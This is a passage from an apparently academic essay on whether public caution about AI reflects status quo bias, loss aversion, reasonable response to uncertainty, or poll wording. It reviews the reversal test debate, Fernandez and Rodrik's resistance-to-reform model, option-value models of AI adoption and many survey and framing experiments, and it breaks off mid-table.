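Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way of meeting its burden of proof. He disagrees with them partly about risk. He sees common ground between many opponents of enhancement and defenders of the precautionary principle, who hold, roughly, that a serious possible harm is a reason to hold back even without proof that it will occur. Someone with this outlook can reject change in either direction because they think the consequences of the present level are better known, even if they don't think that level is best.

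Bostrom and Ord's partial answer is that even a risk-averse person should count the dangers that a change would reduce. AI might help prevent a pandemic as well as help cause one. This shows that both kinds of danger matter, but someone still has to estimate them, and an opponent who does so and finds the new dangers larger has met the burden.

Clarke also doubts that the Australopithecus tribe had so much to gain. With modern intelligence its members would presumably have lived longer, but he cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as people in industrialised societies. He also distinguishes the side effects of an enhancement that works from the damage caused by an attempt that backfires. With AI, mass unemployment would be an example of the first and a system that escapes human control would be an example of the second. Bostrom and Ord leave much of the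 second kind of harm out of their example by assuming that the method is medically safe. An argument about AI that likewise assumes safety leaves out one of the public's main reasons for caution, the fear of AI that acts on its own to harm people.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more basic complaint in 2007. In his view, Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. He says they treat a human being as a set of parameters to be optimised one at a time, and ignore that people judge new technology from within a particular history and way of life. Nordmann also objects to the shift in the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to provide evidence that the threat is real, so he thinks people who promote a speculative future should have to provide evidence too. He compares the shift to creationists'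 demand that biologists offer absolute proof of evolution.

Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists are trying to escape a large body of evidence, and no similar body of evidence counts against enhancement. Nordmann's complaint about speculation is also weaker now than when he made it. One of his examples was Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, and that possibility no longer looks far-fetched.

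His point about parameters has more force. "How much AI?" is a poor question if people care mainly about what AI is for and who controls it. Many people welcome AI as an aid to human judgement but not as a replacement for it, and they might have no view about the right amount. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they set out to check judgements about consequences and left other moral objections open. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it means they don't apply to someone who objects, whatever the results, to machines deciding who gets bail.

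Inequality raises a similar problem. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, describes opponents of enhancement as arguing that new technologies will not solve inequality or social injustice. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites could. But they admit that if a person has average welfare, raising or lowering it makes society less equal, so by that measure the present is a local optimum.

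The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which is often whether the benefits of a change justify the burdens of making it. In the poison story, an emergency justifies the therapy, and society has already borne those burdens by the time the second question comes up. Suppose an AI system brings a company and its staff a net gain of 20 a year, but installing it and retraining people costs 300. Once it is running, nobody should remove it. But introducing it is worthwhile only if it lasts more than fifteen years, so a person could consistently oppose installing it and later oppose removing it. Bostrom and Ord's test does cover burdens that arise after the poison disappears, such as adapting schools to more intelligent pupils, but not those of the original intervention. With AI, much of the disruption to people's jobs would come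 when the systems are introduced.

A different objection is that the tests check for bias on one side only. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, contrasts the charge of status quo bias with the opposite charge of bias in favour of progress. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of progress bias. The reversal test would not settle the matter, because someone who wants more of every new technology never rejects both an increase and a decrease, and so always passes. An enthusiast who underestimates the dangers of AI would pass as easily as one who has judged them correctly.

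## The view that public caution is a reasonable response to uncertain losses

A majority can reject a change that would benefit most people, even if no one is biased. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed this in *Resistance to Reform*, where they tried to explain why governments so often fail to adopt policies that economists think would make a country richer. The voters in their model are rational, look ahead, and weigh gains and losses equally (λ = 1). They know how many people will gain and how many will lose, but some of them don't know which group they will be in.

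### A vote among 100 people

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to introduce AI throughout their economy. Forty-nine of them have skills that AI makes more valuable, and they know they will each gain 1 unit. Of the other 51, 10 will gain 1 unit and 41 will lose 1, but nobody can tell in advance who the 10 are. Each of the 51 therefore has an expected loss of (41 − 10) / 51, or about 0.61 units, and votes no. The proposal fails by 51 votes to 49, although 59 people would have gained and the net gain would have been 59 − 41 = 18 units.

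If the government introduces AI anyway, the 10 find out they have gained and join the 49, so a vote to reverse the decision fails by 59 to 41. Fernandez and Rodrik think something similar happened with free trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender.

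Alesina and Passarelli's model of loss-averse voters predicts the same sequence, so growing support after a change fits either explanation. The models differ in who changes their mind. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, only the 10 change their minds, because they have learned that they personally gain, while the 41 losers still want the old economy back.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a proposal that most of them come to regret. If 40 of the 100 will gain 3, 60 will lose 1 and nobody knows who is who, everyone expects to gain (120 − 60) / 100 = 0.6 and votes yes. Once the 60 losers know who they are, they can repeal it. But voters who reject a proposal never find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik call the result a bias towards the status quo, but the bias is in the collective outcome, and no individual voter has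 made an error of judgement.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers in return for their votes. If each of the 59 winners paid about 0.7, they could cover the losses of all 41 losers and each still gain about 0.3. After the change, however, the 59 would have a majority and could vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters who foresee this have reason to distrust the offer. A call-centre worker who hears that AI's profits will pay for a generous new benefit might reasonably doubt that a majority will still want to fund it in ten years.

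The economist Ciccone's *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment with the same main title, objects that the same kind of uncertainty can also help a reform to pass and survive. Workers can limit their losses by staying in their old industry if a new one doesn't suit them, which makes the reform a more attractive gamble. Those who move then have a reason to keep the reform. Ciccone also notes that if voters know only the overall distribution of gains and losses, they pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. In the example, if the 49 knew as little as everyone else, all 100 would expect to gain 0.18 and would pass the proposal unanimously. Equally uninformed voters would reject a proposal that gave 59 people 1 each and took 2 from each of the other 41, though an informed majority would pass it.

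So the proposal fails because some people already know they will win while the remaining majority face poor odds, not because of uncertainty alone. AI may be like this if investors and engineers can be fairly confident of gaining while most office workers cannot.

Laboratory evidence for the model is mixed. Cason and Mui, in *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, found that uncertainty about who would gain made reform less common, as the model predicts. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, did not. They divided 320 people into groups of five and gave each person 240 points. In one version, a reform would raise two known members to 366 points. One of the other three would also rise to 366 and two would fall to 171, but they didn't know who would gain, and each would lose 4 points on average. Self-interested voters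 would have rejected the reform in every group. Yet 10 of the 16 groups passed it at the first vote, compared with 12 of 16 when everyone knew their own result in advance.

An expected loss of 4 points in 240 is small, and many participants accepted it in exchange for a larger total. Others voted against reforms that would have made them richer because they disliked the inequality. Real voters probably care about both the total and inequality. The pessimism in Eom and colleagues' survey was also mostly about society. Fernandez and Rodrik's self-interested voters are therefore a better model of people who fear for their own jobs than of the cautious public as a whole.

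### When waiting has value

Caution can also make sense for someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, because delaying an irreversible decision can provide useful information. The OECD calls the value of this information "quasi-option value", an idea that goes back to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. It applies when outcomes are uncertain, a step is hard to reverse, and people may learn more before taking it.

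Suppose a country can hand its tax offices over to AI, but could not rebuild the old service after dismissing the staff. There is a 60% chance that the AI works well, which gains the country 10 a year, and a 40% chance that it works badly, which loses it 10 a year. Over two years, adopting the AI now is worth 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 on average. If the country waits a year and learns from its neighbours how well the AI works, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year it adopts the AI only if it works well, which is worth 60% of 10, or 6, on average. Waiting is better by 2, even though adopting now would also bring a gain on average and the country weighs gains and losses equally.

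The answer changes if the country can reverse its decision or if nobody learns anything during the delay:

| Average value over two years | No way back | Can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 4 | 8 |
| Wait a year and learn | 6 | 6 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |

A country that can reverse its decision should adopt the AI at once, because it gains 2 on average in the first year and keeps the AI for the second year only if it works. Waiting without learning is the worst choice in either column, because it gives up a year of benefits and leaves the country facing the same gamble.

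Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that AI will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using AI cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The probability that a disaster will ever come falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, a planner who is indifferent to risk should adopt it first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and take about 40 years to reach the rest. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because more capable AI would do more damage.

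In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies would adopt AI faster than the optimal pace because they bear only part of the harm. But many of the numbers are illustrative, and the model works only if AI-driven growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which the paper sets at 4%. The median American's answers in Anthropic's survey implied growth above 4% in 2030. If that growth lasted, the model could not be used to calculate an optimal pace.

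It also assumes that society learns about AI's dangers as time passes, regardless of how much people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society discovers harms only through use. Uncertainty is then a reason to adopt AI faster, if society can undo the decision. Even a planner who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good might adopt it to learn whether that expectation is right. If society cannot undo the decision, there is again a case for caution, and the best choice may be to adopt AI on a small scale first.

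In the tax office example, a trial can be better than waiting even if it can't be reversed. Suppose that a trial in a tenth of the offices would reveal whether the AI works, but that those offices could never go back. The trial is worth 0.2 on average in the first year. In the second, there is a 60% chance that the country adopts the AI everywhere and gains 10, and a 40% chance that it is left with a failing AI in a tenth of its offices and loses 1. The total is 0.2 + 6 − 0.4 = 5.8, compared with 4 for adopting the AI everywhere at once and 2 for waiting without a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar case for trials, because a company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how to use AI in its own work.

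The timing of a delay also matters for the most capable models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early period of safety research with a later one of the same length. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models would make it more productive and early findings would be out of date by then. Postponing it also leaves the earlier models less well protected.

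Delay can also do irreversible harm. If waiting a year caused a permanent loss of 3, for example because patients died before a treatment reached them, waiting and learning would be worth 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from adopting at once. Option value therefore supports caution about some uses of AI much more than others. Researchers can test a drug that AI has discovered before anyone takes it, whereas a country that has stopped training translators would need years to replace them. Americans' hopes for medical research and fears for jobs roughly match this difference, although the polls do not show that people reason this way.

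### Gains that go to others and losses without a price

People may accept that AI will make the country richer and still doubt that they will share in the gains. Suppose AI saves companies 300 a month for every household, and a worker expects to lose 100 a month in wages. If she thinks there is only a 25% chance that companies will pass the savings on, she expects to be 25 a month worse off on average (75 − 100 = −25). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mostly American and British surveys, found only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments was often not high either. Someone with these doubts has reason to oppose AI until the promised gains are secure, even if she accepts economists' forecasts of total growth.

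Other losses have no market price. A translator who moves to checking AI's drafts might earn the same wage but lose the pleasure of translating and the respect that came with a rare skill. Someone who measures only money could mistake opposition to such a change for loss aversion. Suppose AI would save a household 150 a month in cheaper goods and cost it 100 in wages, and that the household would pay 80 to keep the old job's meaning and standing. It opposes the change because its total loss of 180 exceeds its gain of 150. An economist who counted only the 150 and the 100 would conclude that λ is above 1.5, even though the household weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1).

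AI can also bring gains that have no market price, such as relief from dull work, so counting unpriced effects does not always favour caution. But these effects make it hard to prove from wages and prices alone that the public gives losses too much weight.

### What predicts attitudes to AI

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers in April and May 2021. The technology workers were finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. The model allows for a person's values affecting their support for AI directly or through the benefits they expect from it.

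Techno-scepticism lowered support for using AI. The researchers measured it by asking whether people agreed with statements such as that new technologies are more about making profits than improving lives, or that technology has become dangerous. The reasonable-caution view would predict this link with distrust. General risk aversion, a tendency to avoid everyday risks, was associated with more support for AI. That counts against the idea that people are cautious about AI because they are timid about everything, although the study did not measure the loss-aversion coefficient, λ.

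Egalitarians, who want greater equality between groups, were also more supportive. If fear of uneven gains were the main reason for caution, they should have been among the most worried. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped that automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies.

Expecting benefits from AI was strongly associated with support for using it, but much less with support for regulating it. Values mattered more for regulation. The full model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, but only 8% without the links from values. The technology workers were 1.17 points more favourable to using AI than the public on a five-point scale, yet the two groups supported government regulation almost equally. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that someone underestimates AI's benefits.

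The survey predates ChatGPT, but *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a newer one of 1,330 US adults from May 2024. Respondents said on seven-point scales how far they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.22 points more concern about AI but only 0.07 points less support for developing it. Many people seem to want to know more before a release without wanting to abandon the technology, which fits the option-value argument well.

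Trust in science showed the opposite pattern, with each extra point associated with 0.17 points less concern and 0.22 points more support. Palm and colleagues also found that people who wanted Silicon Valley to be free to innovate were more supportive of AI, but that question comes close to measuring support for AI itself. Part of the techno-scepticism scale has the same problem, because it includes discomfort with new technologies. Someone who is uncomfortable with technology in general will probably be uncomfortable with AI, and the correlation does not show whether they have a good reason.

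### How to tell reasonable caution from bias

A person who simply dislikes change can still mention distrust or uncertainty when a pollster asks for a reason. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume in their model that values shape attitudes to AI, but a different model could fit the same data. They also cite research suggesting that cultural values can bias how people process information.

Supporters of AI may rationalise too. The technology workers saw more benefit to society than the public did in self-driving cars (by 1.29 points) and in automating labour (by 0.76). This could be motivated reasoning, since their careers may depend on such products. But they saw slightly less benefit than the public in recommendation systems, which are also a large business, so the evidence for this is mixed.

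A survey experiment could test whether public caution comes from weighing the odds or from attachment to the present, without relying on the reasons people give. Researchers could describe the same AI service to two groups, with the same odds of success and no cost of switching. One group would read that the service is already running and decide whether to remove it, while the other would decide whether to introduce it. People who weigh the odds should prefer the same outcome in both groups. If each group prefers whatever it already has, the cause is attachment to the present.

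Another experiment could remove the uncertainty by telling participants that AI will definitely save them 150 a month and cost them 100, with nothing else about their work changing. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters would accept, because they would know they are among the winners. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and judges the two amounts separately would still refuse.

Researchers could test for option value by varying whether a delay would produce better information. People who want to wait for that information should lose interest in a delay that produces none, whereas people who want the world to stay as it is would still welcome the delay.

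Researchers could interview the same workers before and after their employer introduces AI. If support rises only among those who gain, Fernandez and Rodrik's explanation fits. If it rises just as much among people whose pay and prospects have worsened, they have probably got used to the change, as Alesina and Passarelli's model predicts. The researchers would also have to record who had retrained, because Ciccone's argument implies that workers who have already retrained may defend the new system even if the change, including the retraining, has left them worse off.

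## The view that the answers depend on the wording

Both explanations so far assume that polls measure an attitude to AI that people already have. On a third view, many people have no settled opinion. Few of them have ever had to decide whether AI is developing too fast, so when a pollster asks, they base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline, a chatbot they used that morning, or a phrase in the question. Someone who would say "too fast" after reading about layoffs might say "about right" after reading about a new drug. If so, the poll partly creates the opinion it records, and the answer may not reflect any stable weighting of gains and losses, whether biased or reasonable.

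Experts disagree about AI too. Models of which jobs are vulnerable to AI differ widely in their forecasts, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* suggests this is one reason public opinion is not settled.

The number of people who say they have no opinion depends heavily on how a researcher asks. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked people in three countries in late 2024 to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. A language model classed 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 29% of people did not know or wrote something the model could not classify. The survey in EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* instead offered a list of answers about AI and American workers. In that survey, 42% chose "threat", 28% chose "opportunity",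 24% expected little overall effect, and only 6% were unsure.

The comparison is rough, because writing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box, and some people who wrote nothing useful may have had a view. But some who ticked a box had probably not thought about the question until they saw the options.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Two people can answer the same question about AI while thinking of different things. In the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants defined AI as a machine that does what humans do, and others as something that humans design and program. Some described it as computation, and some as a sentient being that acts on its own. By the end of the study, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions that the researchers tried made people less likely to focus on the idea that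 AI is conscious.

Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* uses such differences to explain why two 2025 polls seem to disagree. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, by 42% to 41%, on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most had thought only about their own use, such as finding information or saving time. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, most often job losses.

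| What people had in mind | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviews can't establish that, because nobody assigned people at random to think about one thing or the other. Someone who already dislikes AI may be more likely to bring up job losses when asked to explain. Better evidence comes from the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, who asked the same people about the risk to society and the risk to themselves. Twice as many saw a high risk for society as for themselves.

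Reactions also depend on which use of AI people read about. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 US adults three short news items, one each on language, medicine and dating. One group read about AI advances, namely chatbots such as GPT-4, software that detects cervical cancer in images, and digital companions. The comparison group read about other scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Because the two groups read about different inventions, the word "AI" may account for only part of the gap.

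### Three speeches by an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues also tested how far a short text could change people's answers. They surveyed 11,418 people: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They randomly gave most participants one of three statements by an invented politician, and gave a control group of 3,304 no statement.

In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both sets of predictions and promises. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

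The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The statements changed that share by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| United States | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |

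The combined result looks like loss aversion. Bad news moved people about two and a half times as far as good news, close to the traditional estimate of λ. The optimistic statement also had more people to persuade. It reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and they outnumbered the optimists by more than three to one.

But the 4.1-point difference between the two effects is uncertain. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 4 points. The difference also comes almost entirely from Italy. In the United States and Germany, the good and bad news had nearly equal effects. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between countries, so Italians may not be unusual, but the American and German results show little sign of a general tendency to weigh losses more heavily.

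Even a reliable difference would not show loss aversion, because the two statements do not describe a gain and a loss of the same size. Neither gives a number of jobs. The pessimistic statement mentions lower wages and tycoons, but the optimistic one does not include higher wages or a fairer distribution. A reader who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) could reasonably judge the loss to be larger than the gain.

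The politician's promises create another problem, because promoting AI is also a way of intervening. A reader convinced by the optimistic statement might answer "yes, politicians should intervene" because they want the government to subsidise AI. Support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation rose by 3.3 points among people who read that statement. The question therefore probably understates how persuasive the statement was. When people gave reasons for their answers, the optimistic statement raised the share who made pro-market arguments by 8.3 points, and the pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. Both groups seem to have repeated some of what they had just read.

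The results differed when Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of three Change.org petitions, which made the same cases as the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3 percentage points, mostly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition. The balanced statement reduced it by 3.5 points, mostly because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, although it should have produced more signatures if the threat of losses moves people more than the prospect of gains.

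Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. Supporters of the wording view can take this as a sign that the first answers were shallow. But one would also expect the difference to fade if people had an underlying opinion and returned to it once they had forgotten the speech.

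### Good news and bad news in other experiments

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an early experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that single-sentence messages had small effects. Support for developing AI was 59% after a hopeful "social progress" message, 55% after a "Pandora's box" message about the dangers of AI, and 58% with neither.

Longer texts change people's answers more. The 1,330 Americans whom Palm and colleagues surveyed in May 2024 were also the control group for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. They read only a brief definition of AI. Another 829 people read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read a 405-word one about its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, the article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and their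 support for developing it by 0.24. The article on risks lowered them by 0.80 and 0.67. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not reduce it.

The bad news again had at least twice the effect of the good news, but the articles were matched by topic, not by the size of the gains and losses they described. On education, for example, one group read that AI could tailor teaching to each pupil, while the other read that students might no longer learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. Nobody can say whether that loss is as large as the gain. Readers may also have found the warnings more believable, since companies that sell AI have already told them about its benefits.

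In research on AI's environmental effects, the pattern reversed from one question to the next. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed US adults a text about energy that AI could save or a text about energy that it consumes, and compared both groups with people who read neither. The full sample was 2,142. Each row below uses a single scale, so the two effects in it are comparable:

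| Effect in points on | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | no clear effect | −10.5 |
| Intention to use AI in future | no clear effect | −9.3 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | no clear effect | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
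| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | +11.2 | no clear effect |

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because each text had most influence on the questions closest to its subject. The good news was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies and thermostats are for, while the bad news was about AI in general. If people simply gave more weight to bad news, it should have had the larger effect in every row. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

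Comparing job losses with job gains comes closer to a fair test. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports one experiment with 1,202 people in the UK and another with 1,200 in the United States. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, one group read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and the other read about the opposite. People who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

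These descriptions are mirror images, but the two groups were compared only with each other. Suppose trust is 10 points lower in the group that read about losses. The bad news might have lowered trust by 8 points and the good news raised it by 2, or the bad news might have lowered it by 2 and the good news raised it by 8. Without a third group that reads neither description, there's no way to tell whether losses counted for more.

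In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) also used complementary texts. They gave 1,150 people in Germany a positive or negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside people, then asked how risky, beneficial and valuable such robots were. In predicting value, perceived risk had a weight of −0.52 and perceived benefit a weight of 0.45 among readers of the positive article, compared with −0.69 and 0.63 among readers of the negative one. The weight on risk was heavier after the negative article, as loss aversion would suggest, but so was the weight on benefit, and the ratio of risk to benefit hardly changed (1.16 after the positive article and 1.10 after the negative). Among readers of the negative article, the riskier people thought the robots were, the less the perceived benefits added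 to the robots' value. These weights are correlations between ratings, so their ratio is not an estimate of λ.

### The same facts in different words

All the experiments so far use emphasis framing, in which groups read different facts. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to give every group the same facts.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether language that makes AI sound human changes people's views of it. Their 815 participants answered questions about AI, read several pages of articles and then answered questions on the same topics again. Most participants read one of two versions of neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the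 mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including fear of losing control over AI, expectations about AI replacing doctors and teachers, and views of its overall effect on society. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured human-like language having no effect on 12 of the measures and was inconclusive on the other.

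A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became less positive about AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on AI replacing human work hardly changed. Hou and colleagues infer that the content of a text may matter more than its style. If so, the strongest version of the wording view is harder to defend, because changing one's mind after reading new arguments is a normal way to form an opinion.

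Human-like language is only one kind of wording, however, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss can have a large effect. The disease problem, in which people choose between a certain programme and a gamble, still produces this effect among Americans. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, average support for the gamble was 2.85 on a six-point scale when the description gave the number of lives saved and 3.84 when it gave the number of deaths. The averages were similar in a later wave, at 2.83 and 3.76.

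None of the AI experiments above uses a matched pair like this. A researcher could tell one group that a company bringing in AI will keep 900 of its 1,000 staff, and tell another group that the company will dismiss 100.

A test of loss aversion would give one group a forecast of, for example, 10,000 jobs gained, a second group a forecast of 10,000 jobs lost, and a third group a forecast of no change. The researcher would also ask how likely people thought their forecast was, because a threat that people believe will move them more than a promise they doubt. Loss aversion predicts that the loss would lower support by more than the gain raised it, even among people who found the two forecasts equally believable. No one seems to have run such an experiment yet, although conjoint studies that vary jobs and prices come closer than the speeches and news articles do.

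### How much the wording can explain

Defenders of the polls reply that if a text moves answers by only a few points, the wording cannot account for a large majority. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 61% of people would still have wanted politicians to intervene after reading the optimistic speech. The gap is wider in the AP-NORC poll, where 64% said that AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slow.

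Random answers from people without an opinion cannot easily explain that gap either. If some people chose at random among "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", they made up at most 24% of respondents, because only 8% said "too slow". Without that 24%, 56 of the remaining 76 people in every hundred, or 74%, said "too fast", so random answers would make the real majority look smaller.

The undecided might instead all lean the same way because of the question or the latest news. If 30% had no opinion and all of them said "too fast", another 34% would still have meant that answer, more than four times as many as said "too slow".

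Some evidence also suggests that many opinions about AI are fairly stable. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents expected a range of harmful economic effects, while 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers in at least some ways. Only 17% were highly uncertain. Respondents' policy preferences also matched their beliefs. For example, those who expected AI to replace workers favoured taxing and regulating it. Among the written answers that Battiston and colleagues collected, the language model rated 54% of the pessimistic ones as highly certain, compared with 40% of the optimistic ones.

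People's ranking of the dangers is also hard to shift. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the UK. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people continued to rate as more likely than catastrophe.

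Even a dramatic forecast may have little effect on people's answers. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060 for job losses from transformative AI, or no date in the control group. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected the losses to come or how much they supported measures such as retraining. Many participants may not have believed the forecast, so the result is better evidence that a single message has a weak effect than that their opinions were firm.

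The same limit applies to the whole reply, because a participant reads one speech or article, while the public has had years of news about AI. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up if people see similar messages every week. The speeches in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect after about two months, but participants encountered them only once.

Changing the question can also move the results much further than showing respondents a text first. The difference between Ipsos's even split and Pew's 50% to 10%, and the 24-point gap on education between Quinnipiac and Annenberg, which offered different answer options, are both far larger than the effect of any speech. The polls that ask about pace agree more closely, and clear majorities in them say AI is moving too fast.

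## Whether lost jobs outweigh lower prices and new jobs

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. The scenarios involved either generative AI or offshoring (moving work to other countries), and combined job losses or gains with higher or lower prices, according to the summary *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*. In every scenario, people were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats.

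This result counts against the view that the public will reject any change that costs jobs. But people may just care a great deal about prices, and a test of loss aversion has to compare equal losses and gains of the same thing. An earlier experiment by four of the same researchers comes close to allowing that comparison.

### A company that automates

For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022. Everyone read about a manufacturing company that introduces a new computer-based technology and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the decision was fair.

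A sixth of the participants read only about harms to workers, in a text where a long-serving employee predicted that up to 150 people would become unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall, with no numbers given. The average fairness rating was 3.23 in the first group and 3.68 in the second.

The remaining two-thirds each saw four tables with numbers and gave an average rating of 3.37. People who read the vague description gave a higher rating, so they may have imagined a better trade-off than the typical table showed. They probably did not assume the worst, which a strong bias against change might have led them to do.

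In the tables, the company starts with 200 high-skilled workers, such as AI specialists, and 200 low-skilled factory workers. In the US and Canadian version they earn $100,000 and $30,000 a year. The researchers randomly varied what happened next. The online appendix by Magistro and colleagues gives the effect of each change on the fairness rating, averaged over all the other features:

| Change in the scenario | Effect on fairness (points) |
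|---|---|
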